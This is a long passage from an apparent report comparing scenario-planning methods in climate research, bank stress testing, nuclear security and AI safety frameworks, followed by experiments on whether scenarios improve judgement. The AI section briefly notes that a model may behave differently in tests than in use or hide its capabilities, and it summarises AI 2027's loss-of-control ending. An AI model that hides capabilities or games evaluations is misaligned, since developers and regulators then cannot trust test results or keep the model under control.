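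Planners can also base new scenarios on the blackout. It began at midday in mild weather, and most people had power again by morning. A new scenario could move it to a January evening, or have the first attempt to restart the grid fail, so that hospitals run out of fuel for their generators.

### When the ending seems inevitable

The EgyptAir example is persuasive partly because we know what happened in 2001. An analyst in 1999 could have written dozens of equally plausible variations that never came true. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was.

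Baruch Fischhoff published the original experiment in 1975. Five groups of 20 people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other four that a different one of the outcomes had occurred.

| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate when told this was the ending |
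|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Everyone read the same account, but each ending seemed much more likely to the people who believed it had happened. That belief also changed which facts in the account they considered important. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained. Telling investigators to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough to remove the bias.

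In the Spanish case, the high voltage on 22 April now looks like an obvious warning. To judge whether it was, investigators would need to know how often voltage had been that high without a blackout. If it had been that high on fifty earlier days, engineers would have had much less reason to be alarmed.

Making people explain how things could have ended differently can reduce the bias. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's case history with three possible diagnoses. Among those who were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct, fewer showed the bias if they first had to give a reason for each of the three. But Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that asking people for ten reasons why an event might have turned out otherwise made the bias worse than asking for two. People struggled to think of ten, and seem to have concluded that the real outcome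 had been hard to avoid.

Reviewers can also judge a decision without knowing how badly it ended. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of cases, telling some that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. The share who rated the same care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Strictly, this is outcome bias, which affects how people judge a decision rather than how predictable they think the result was. It is still a strong reason to keep the outcome from reviewers where possible.

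Experts from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led ENTSO-E's panel. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel published a factual account in October 2025 and its analysis of causes in March 2026. Publishing the facts first makes it harder to leave out those that do not fit the final explanation, but there is little direct evidence that it reduces hindsight bias. Researchers have tested most remedies for the bias on short written cases, not on investigations that last a year. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 review of 95 studies found that the bias is moderate on average, with an effect size of 0.39.

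People remember their old forecasts poorly, so planners can help future investigators by keeping dated copies of their scenarios, probabilities and signposts. A company reviewing a smaller incident could also show an engineer from another firm the control-room data up to a certain minute and ask what they would do, without revealing what happened next. This would not have worked for the Spanish committee, whose members already knew about the blackout.

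## How do scenario methods differ between fields?

Climate researchers, bank supervisors, nuclear regulators and AI developers all use scenarios, but they differ in what they vary, how they keep a scenario consistent and whether they say how likely it is. They also use scenarios for different decisions, and some face an opponent who adapts to their plans. Security planners can copy several of these practices but lack the data or models that others require.

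### Climate research: storylines joined to models

A climate scenario begins as a storyline, such as one in which governments abandon their climate policies. Modelling teams use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together, to estimate how much greenhouse gas people would emit each year under that storyline. Climate scientists put those emissions into Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, the oceans and the carbon cycle, to estimate how much the planet would warm.

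Earth system models need so much computing time that research groups around the world have to agree on a small set of scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the seven they have chosen for the next round.

| Scenario | Storyline |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies, and renewable energy spreads more slowly |
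| High-to-Low | The same until the second half of the century, then rapid cuts to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | The same until 2040, then gradual cuts to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Low | Emissions fall far enough that warming probably stays below 2°C |
| Very Low | Emissions fall rapidly, and warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible before returning to it by 2100 |
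| Low-to-Negative | Cuts start later than in Very Low, and people then remove more greenhouse gas than they emit |

Different teams can interpret the same storyline differently, so the organisers pick one version of each as the "marker" for everyone to use.

The integrated assessment models do much of the consistency checking. If a model balances energy supply and demand, for example, a storyline cannot include coal consumption without power stations or factories that use the coal. Politics is harder to check this way, and the cross-impact study of the IPCC's older storylines found that some were much less consistent than others.

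Van Vuuren and colleagues also deliberately accept one inconsistency. All seven scenarios assume that climate change does no damage, so in the High scenario, heat and floods never slow the economy that produces the emissions. They leave the damage out because other researchers will use the results to estimate it, and they acknowledge that the assumption matters most in the scenarios with the most warming.

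They do not give the scenarios probabilities, because that would require subjective judgements that researchers do not share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, which is stricter than being possible. They also expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios in between, since they designed those two to reach the limits of what is plausible.

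Climate scientists attach probabilities to how the climate would respond to a given path of emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, ran a preliminary version of the Medium scenario 841 times through a simple climate model. Half the runs showed more than 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and 90 per cent showed between 2.1 and 3.7°C. The range is conditional on governments keeping their current policies and does not include an estimate of how likely that is.

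### How a worst case became the expected future

The new set replaces one that included a very high emissions pathway. Researchers published the original version of that pathway, RCP8.5, in 2011. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. According to Hausfather and colleagues, its creators meant it as a worst case, and it was at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy.

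Many people nevertheless described it as "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly attribute this to poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The name probably added to the confusion, because 8.5 refers to the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap, in watts per square metre, and doesn't indicate that the pathway is extreme.

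The mistake also distorts estimates of progress. If RCP8.5 is the starting point, policy and technology seem to have cut expected warming by 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues think a fairer starting point is the average of the scenarios without climate policy, about 3.5°C, which gives a reduction of about 0.7°C. They stress that nobody can know where the world was heading.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. A reply, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), defended the RCP8.5 pathway because its total emissions so far were within 1 per cent of the real total. The reply also described RCP8.5 as the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The match with past emissions is weak support for using the pathway to 2100, because scenarios that are close together for their first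 fifteen years can end far apart. It better supports using the pathway to study risks over the next few decades.

By 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues judged such high emissions implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the final versions of the new scenarios range from 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the old ones. The bottom of the range rose because the world can no longer plausibly avoid passing 1.5°C, at least for a time.

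President Trump responded in May 2026 by declaring that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Prater (2026), in *Factcheck*, notes that the IPCC had published no such admission and does not develop or own the scenarios. The IPCC published the older set in 2000, but research groups now run the process. Dropping a worst case after conditions change does not mean a forecast failed, though Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible.

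The same confusion may already be returning. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) criticises a newspaper article co-written by Hausfather for calling the new scenarios "forecasts", and warns that people will use them to bring RCP8.5 back. He is right that "forecasts" is the wrong word, but very high warming does not require RCP8.5's emissions. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary by the IAMC, the consortium of integrated assessment modellers, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new High scenario if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Someone planning a sea wall should therefore ask whether an extreme figure comes from extreme emissions or from an extreme climate response to ordinary emissions.

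Climate scenarios also take years to prepare. In the previous round, modellers started producing the emissions data in 2015 and finished the main climate simulations in 2020, by which time several of the projected years had passed. Results from the new round should inform the IPCC's next reports and the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. A five-year delay is tolerable for decisions that run to 2100, but a hostile state could change its methods several times in five years.

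### Bank supervision: one recession for every bank

Bank supervisors impose a single severe scenario on all the banks they test. In the United States, the Federal Reserve writes a scenario for the economy over nine quarters and collects data on each bank's loans and investments. It then runs its own models to project each bank's losses and income, so a bank cannot pass by using more optimistic models (Federal Reserve, 2026).

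The table shows the main variables in the last two rounds, with how far each one moves.

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Ten-year government bond rate | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

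The parts have to fit together as they might in a real recession. People who lose their jobs default on loans, forced sales push down house prices, and interest rates fall as the economy weakens. A framework for designing the scenarios guides these choices and makes the test harder when the economy is strong, so that banks do not run down their capital in a boom. For example, unemployment reaches 10 per cent in both scenarios, so it rises further when it starts lower.

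In the 2026 round, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose almost $708 billion under the scenario. Their combined capital ratio (shareholders' money as a share of assets weighted for risk) would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent, still above the legal minimum of 4.5 per cent. The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in recent years. This does not show that the banks had become safer, because ten more banks took part than in 2025 and the scenario's smaller cut in interest rates raised projected income from lending.

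The test normally determines how much capital each bank must hold. If a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent in the scenario, and its planned dividends for a year equal another half point, its stress capital buffer is 3.5 points. The supervisor adds this to the 4.5 per cent minimum, so the bank must hold at least 8 per cent, plus any surcharge for its size, or face limits on dividends and bonuses. In 2026, however, the Federal Reserve froze the buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models, so the latest results did not change any bank's requirement.

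The main dispute is how much banks should know in advance. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and ask for comments on them and on the scenarios. One of its governors, Barr (2025), objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicting that banks would move into assets whose risk the models underestimate and buy temporary protection they could not maintain in a crisis.

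Suppose a bank makes $10 billion of one type of loan. The model predicts a 2 per cent loss, or $200 million, but the bank privately expects 5 per cent, or $500 million. The test then requires less capital for these loans than the bank's own forecast would, so the bank makes more of them. Other banks can read the same model and do the same, which exposes the whole system to one mistake. Barr calls this a "model monoculture".

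Barr also expected banks to object to the parts of the test that raised their requirements and stay silent about the parts that lowered them, so that each round of comments would weaken the test. He wanted the models to be conservative partly because the test leaves out contagion, the extra losses that banks cause one another when several get into trouble together.

Banks reply that a test that sets a legal requirement should be open to challenge. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in 2024 that public comment on models and scenarios would have considerable benefits and few drawbacks. Members of Congress who opposed the change compared it to an "open-book exam", according to Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*. They also quoted the Federal Reserve's earlier warning that full disclosure would let banks improve their results without materially reducing their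 risks.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr casting the only vote against (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on a Chinese financial news site). From 2028, supervisors will average each bank's last two results, so a bank whose results imply buffers of 3 and 5 points will have to hold a buffer of 4. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr had calculated that changes to three groups of models would make projected capital look about $115 billion higher, and he doubted that changes elsewhere would keep offsetting this.

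Banks' behavior under the new rules can't be observed yet, but they have an obvious incentive to study the models. Supervisors could reduce the problem by also running unannounced scenarios that have no effect on capital. In 2023, Barr supported several exploratory scenarios because a single recession scenario leaves out other dangers, according to regreport.info's *Fed's top supervisor backs 'multiple exploratory scenarios'* (2023). He added that models trained on past data may fail in a once-in-a-lifetime pandemic or after a major change in technology.

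### Nuclear security: an attacker the site must defeat

Nuclear regulators have very few real attacks to learn from, so they cannot build models as bank supervisors do. Instead, they write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat, including their number, training and equipment, and whether an employee helps them. This is a threat model rather than a scenario, but site planners use it to write scenarios by working out the routes such attackers could take.

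The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body for nuclear safety and security, advises governments to start with a threat assessment. Intelligence services and police list the groups that might attack a nuclear site and what each can do. Officials set aside capabilities they do not find credible and combine the rest into one or more imagined adversaries. They then decide which attackers the site's owner must be able to stop and which the state will deal with. This choice is partly political because defending against a stronger attacker costs more.

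Officials check a scenario's consistency mostly by judgement. For example, an imagined group should not combine the secrecy of two people with the equipment of twenty. Comparing it with real groups helps catch such mistakes.

Engineers can quantify a site's defences without estimating how likely an attack is. For each route, they estimate the chance that guards reach the attackers in time and the chance that the guards then win, and multiply the two. If both are 90 per cent, the site stops 81 per cent of attacks by that route. If it stops 90 per cent by a second route and 50 per cent by a third, the relevant figure is 50 per cent rather than the average of about 74, because attackers who have studied the site will choose the third route.

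American inspectors also stage mock attacks at each nuclear power station at least once every three years. These attacks can reveal a route the planners missed, though safety rules limit what the mock attackers may do.

Any design basis threat leaves out attackers stronger than the ones it describes. Under American rules dating from 1967, nuclear power station owners do not have to defend against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left deliberate crashes by large airliners out of the design basis threat, and relied on airport and airline security to prevent them. Two years later it required the designers of new reactors to assess the effects of such a crash.

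The industry's costs can also influence where officials set the limit. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors said this created the appearance that the commission had considered what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists could do. If officials set the limit that way, a site can pass every test and still fail to stop a realistic attacker.

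Governments keep the details secret because attackers who knew the limit could exceed it. Barr makes a similar argument against publishing the bank models. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing that a threat is out of date.

### Advanced AI: thresholds and safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. A threat scenario in a framework is usually a short description of a kind of harm, such as a criminal using a model to attack a computer network, and the level of capability at which that harm becomes a serious concern. The company then states what it will do if a model reaches that level. For example, if a model could break into well-defended networks without human help, the company might limit access to it and protect it better against theft.

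Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

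Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. They focused on known categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, so an outsider cannot tell when a company has crossed its own limit.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may be more careful in practice than its score suggests, and one with a detailed framework may be less careful. They work for SaferAI, whose researchers helped write the standard they used. The low scores therefore depend partly on how much of that standard one accepts. The finding about undefined limits depends less on the standard, because anyone can check the frameworks' wording.

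AI developers face people who look for ways around their safeguards. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, and might even hide what it can do. A good test result would then be as misleading as one from a bank that had learned the models used to test it.

### Joining scenarios to estimates of risk

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), also mostly from SaferAI, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI developers should combine scenarios with estimates of likelihood and harm. They regard a model's score on a capability test as only one input, because the risk also depends on who would misuse the model, what else that person would need, and how much damage would follow.

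They argue that an estimate made without a scenario can miss whole routes to harm, but that a scenario does not help anyone weigh a risk against a benefit unless it comes with an estimate. Scenarios also show which steps depend on one another, and ignoring those dependencies can make an estimate badly wrong.

Suppose an attacker using an AI model has to find a flaw in an electricity company's network, avoid detection and reach the control system. On average, attackers succeed at each step half the time. Multiplying the three steps gives 12.5 per cent. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80 per cent of the time, while the others succeed 20 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, yet the chance of completing all three is

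½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.26,

or 26 per cent, about twice the first answer. An analyst who had written out the scenario would have noticed that the attacker's skill affects every step.

The estimate's accuracy still depends on its inputs. If one attacker in five is skilled, the estimate falls to 11 per cent, and nobody has reliable data on that share. Touzet and colleagues recommend asking experts in a structured way, reporting the uncertainty and updating the estimate after tests and incidents. Regulators could then compare the estimate with a level of risk set in advance.

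They also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of this kind with fixed requirements, such as a design basis threat, that a system must meet regardless of probability. They want the same for the worst AI risks but accept that developers do not yet understand the inner workings of their models well enough to give firm guarantees.

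Mengesha and colleagues, by contrast, did not assign likelihoods to the scenarios in their AI crisis pilot. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model needs at least a rough estimate of likelihood to compare the model's risks with its benefits, but a government can decide who would take charge in a crisis without one.

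### Five worlds and one story

The UK's Government Office for Science takes a broader view in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds. Mengesha and colleagues name two of them, "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". An earlier set from the office, published in 2023, also had five scenarios, which differed in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. Even with two values each, those five drivers would give 32 combinations, so the office had to leave most of them out.

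Mengesha and colleagues note that *AI Scenarios 2030* explores possible worlds without concentrating on what a government would have to do in them. They checked their own crisis scenarios against it and judged that each could occur in at least two of its five worlds, so a minister could not dismiss any of the crises by rejecting just one world. But most of the crises fit the Take-off world better than the Slow Burn world, so the set covers a decade of slow progress less well.

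*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a single story in much more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in February 2027, AI outperforms the best human programmers the following month, and machines far exceed human intelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, they slow down and people stay in control.

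The story gives its actors clear motives and puts events in a possible order, so it does well on coherence. It is narrow as a set of scenarios because both endings share the same events until late 2027. It has no scenario that readers who expect slower progress could use to prepare.

Its dates make it easier to check than most scenarios. In February 2026 the writers scored their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, they had expected AI to solve 85 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75 per cent. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

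If that pace continued, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. But the story depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over more of the research, so the pace of 2025 may be a poor guide. The writers also scored themselves, and 2025 was the easiest part to predict. The theft and the loss of control come later, and a correct forecast of test scores provides little evidence about them.

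Many readers took the date in the title of AI 2027 as a forecast, much as RCP8.5 came to be treated as business as usual. The story describes a path that Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered realistic, but his median estimate when he published it was 2028, and some of his colleagues expected the main events even later.

### What security planners can borrow

Climate researchers separate the chance of an event from the chance of its consequences, and the electricity operator can do the same. It has a model of its own grid, so it can estimate how many customers would lose power if three transformers failed. It has no comparable model of the neighbour's leaders, and should not present its guess about them as a modelled estimate. It could also write "worst plausible case" on the cover of Empty Yard so that the board does not treat it as the expected future.

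A government could borrow the common scenario from bank supervisors. It could ask every electricity company to work through the same week of attacks and report which crews and spares it would use. The government might then find that five companies are relying on the same repair crew, a kind of connection the bank test misses. The loss models would not transfer, because they rely on detailed records of loans and past recessions, and no similar record of sabotage exists.

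A design basis threat would tell the operator which attacks it must withstand on its own. The American version would not suit this case well, because it leaves defense against foreign states to the government, and the operator's attackers work for a foreign state. The operator and its government would have to agree on who protects the substations from foreign agents whose attacks fall short of war.

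AI developers' frameworks suggest deciding in advance how to respond to a warning. For example, the operator could commit to reserving a production slot as soon as manufacturers quote a wait of more than two years. If a regulator tests whether companies keep such commitments, it should publish the standard but change the details of the test each year, so that companies cannot prepare for just one version.

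The table's last row uses the UK's national risk assessment as an example of civil security planning. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment excludes emerging risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

| Field | What varies | How planners enforce consistency | Probabilities | Does an adversary adapt? | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate research | Policy, technology and emissions | Storylines and models of the economy and energy | For the climate's response, not for the emissions path | No | Emissions targets and protection against warming |
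| Bank supervision | The severity and form of a recession, changed each year | A design framework that links the economic variables | None for the scenario | Banks can learn the test | How much capital each bank must hold |
| Nuclear security | Routes and tactics, within a fixed limit on the attackers' strength | Officials' judgement and comparison with real groups | For stopping an attack, not for its happening | Yes | Guards, barriers and alarms at each site |
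| Advanced AI | Kind of harm, level of capability and speed of progress | Mostly the writers' judgement | Rarely, though some researchers want them | Yes, and a model may behave differently in tests | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards |
| Civil security planning | Kind of hazard or attack, usually at its worst plausible level | Departments write scenarios and expert panels challenge them | Likelihood bands, with a minimum for inclusion | Yes for attacks, no for natural hazards | Which capabilities to build and which risks to reduce |

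## Does scenario planning improve judgement and decisions?

Scenarios often change what people recommend, but few experiments have tested whether the new recommendations are better. Scenarios can draw people's attention to possibilities they had overlooked, but they can also distract them from better evidence. They do not reliably make people less confident. A large experiment found that a short course in scenario thinking made forecasters slightly more accurate, while a smaller one found that giving people ready-made scenarios made their forecasts worse.

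Little evidence exists on whether scenario planning improves judgement and decisions. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 ways of building scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all conducted on students.

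### Training forecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. During the tournament, one group randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

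The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, as Tetlock's experts had done with Canada's possible futures. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

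The volunteers then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance, and so a 10 per cent chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

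If it does not happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. The table gives average scores in the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
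| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training but worse than those with probability training. Both differences were small, though unlikely to be due to chance. Lower scores are better, and on a yes-or-no question a forecaster scores 0.44 by giving the eventual outcome a 53 per cent chance and 0.41 by giving it 55 per cent. In the middle weeks, scenario training made no difference to people working alone or in teams, and in the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Joining a team helped more than either course. Among untrained forecasters, it cut the last-week score from 0.31 to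 0.22.

We also cannot tell which part of the scenario course helped. The whole gain could have come from the warnings about predicting too much change and about probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, rather than from imagining new futures. The researchers did not test scenario training again, because in the second year they kept only the most effective methods.

The tournament was also very different from ordinary scenario planning. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while planners use scenarios to look years ahead. The organisers wrote the questions, so volunteers gained nothing by thinking of a danger that nobody had asked about.

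In September 2011 the organisers asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the past frequency of such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had a Brier score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This one result is not evidence against the training, since 20 per cent may have been a sensible estimate. But a coast guard commander needs a plan for an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening, and Brier scores do not measure whether such a plan exists.

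### Experts choosing roads, railways and ports

Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like the usual users of scenarios. American transport agencies invited company owners, executives, government planners and consultants to one-day workshops and asked which investments would serve their region over the next 30 years. At a state transport department the experts judged 16 investments, and at an ocean port 15.

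Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then spent the morning in a group working through one scenario. In the afternoon, they heard how other groups had rated the same investments in different scenarios, and answered the original questions again.

By the end, 55 per cent of the judgements had changed at the transport department and 69.5 per cent at the port. Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it rose from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, because some experts became surer while others became less sure. Many of the changes in judgement may have been minor, as the researchers counted even a single step up or down the confidence scale as a change. The port's scale had seven levels and the transport department's had four, which may partly explain why more judgements changed at the port.

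The experts' views usually moved in the direction of the scenario they had been given. The researchers checked this after the morning session, when each expert had worked through only one scenario. At the port, when the group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable, and when the group had voted it wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. Some experts may have followed their colleagues, since the group's vote decided what counted as useful. Either way, working through one scenario for a morning changed their advice about the next 30 years. This is another reason not to copy Mitchell's shortened workshop, in which the group bases its recommendations on a single story.

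People who were already certain changed their minds least. At the port, 37 per cent of the judgements experts had made with complete certainty changed after one scenario, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because someone who is certain that a port needs a new railway cannot become more certain. But managers with fixed views are the people Wack most wanted to reach, and a single session may not be enough to change their minds.

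In a third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure and decide later. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Schoemaker and Phadnis later wrote that scenarios had led these experts towards flexible approaches. The recommendations did shift that way, but half were still for the least flexible option.

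The electricity operator would make a similar shift if it reserved a production slot instead of buying six transformers. Whether that is better depends on how much harm waiting would do. The transport experts may have had good reason to build at once, because American engineers had rated much of the country's infrastructure as poor.

None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who came. Discussing freight for a day with well-informed colleagues might have changed as many minds without scenarios. The experts were also not accountable for their advice, and nobody will know for decades which investments were wise.

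### Do scenarios make people less confident?

Supporters of scenario planning often recommend it to reduce overconfidence, because people who have imagined several futures should be less sure of any one forecast. Two early experiments seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

In 1993 Schoemaker tested how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their estimates. He asked MBA students to forecast quantities they knew about, such as a company's market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. He had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the question for longer.

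In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two scenarios or none. They then asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years on topics including the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Reading any scenario made the students more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

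The two results may not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek separate confidence, which is how strongly someone believes a forecast, from uncertainty, which is how wide a range of outcomes they consider possible. Schoemaker's ranges measure uncertainty. A planner at the electricity operator might expect a transformer in 12 to 18 months, then widen the range to 10 to 36 months after reading two scenarios. She could also feel surer of her new answer because she now has reasons for it. An organisation that wants to know whether scenarios have made its staff more cautious should therefore ask them for a range as well as a confidence rating.

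Other experiments give little support to the idea that an opposing scenario makes people more cautious. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw a second scenario with the opposite outlook made more extreme forecasts from the first one and were more confident in them. A gloomy scenario seems to look gloomier beside a cheerful one. The operator's groups could avoid this by estimating the number of attacks in their own scenario before hearing the others.

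Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by correcting one bias with another. People find a detailed story more believable, which may offset their tendency to consider too few futures. In a reply to their critics, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) describe a controlled experiment on this idea. They indicate that the results pointed against it, but the paper reporting the experiment was still under review when they wrote, and they stress that no single experiment could settle the matter. Even if Schoemaker is right, the two errors may differ in size, so a very detailed scenario could push an estimate from too low to far too high.

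### When scenarios make forecasts worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of the weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand and decided how many of each product to make. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a good and a bad scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. In the good scenario for one phone, customers liked it and demand might rise, while in the bad scenario a dispute with a supplier might hold up production.

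The researchers had invented the data. Demand varied at random around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average error in forecast (units) | Expected sales from production decisions (units) | How useful people found the scenarios (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 | 665 | – |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 | 4.4 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 | 4.3 |

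The students who read scenarios made larger errors and worse production decisions, yet they rated the scenarios as useful. Reading scenarios also did not lead them to allow for more variation in demand, which all three groups greatly underestimated.

Goodwin and colleagues attributed the harm to the last week's figure on each chart. People who extend a chart by eye tend to give the latest figure too much weight. If demand had just risen, students seem to have believed the good scenario and ignored the bad one, and if it had just fallen, they did the reverse. The scenario they believed gave them a reason to treat a random movement as the start of a trend.

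Security staff could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the operator normally suffers about two attacks a month and then has five in one month. A manager who has read both Quiet Border and Empty Yard may decide that Empty Yard has begun, although random variation alone would produce five or more attacks in about one month in twenty. The team therefore needs to set a threshold for each signpost in advance, based on how much the figure usually varies.

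The experiment was a hard test for scenarios because the ones it used contained no information about next week's demand, so they could only harm the forecasts or make no difference. The students also read scenarios written by somebody else. Goodwin and colleagues point to research in which people who wrote their own became less overconfident. They suggest giving the good and bad scenarios to separate groups, or appointing someone to argue for the one people are inclined to dismiss. The result is a good reason to keep scenarios out of short-term forecasts when there are plenty of past data, but it is much weaker evidence about using them for a decision with a five-year horizon and almost no data.

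### Framing and changes of strategy

Scenarios may also help people look past the wording of a choice. A board might approve a plan that keeps 90 per cent of customers supplied but reject the same plan when it is described as cutting off 10 per cent. Psychologists call this framing bias. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also had a better effect on the quality of decisions than traditional planning tools.

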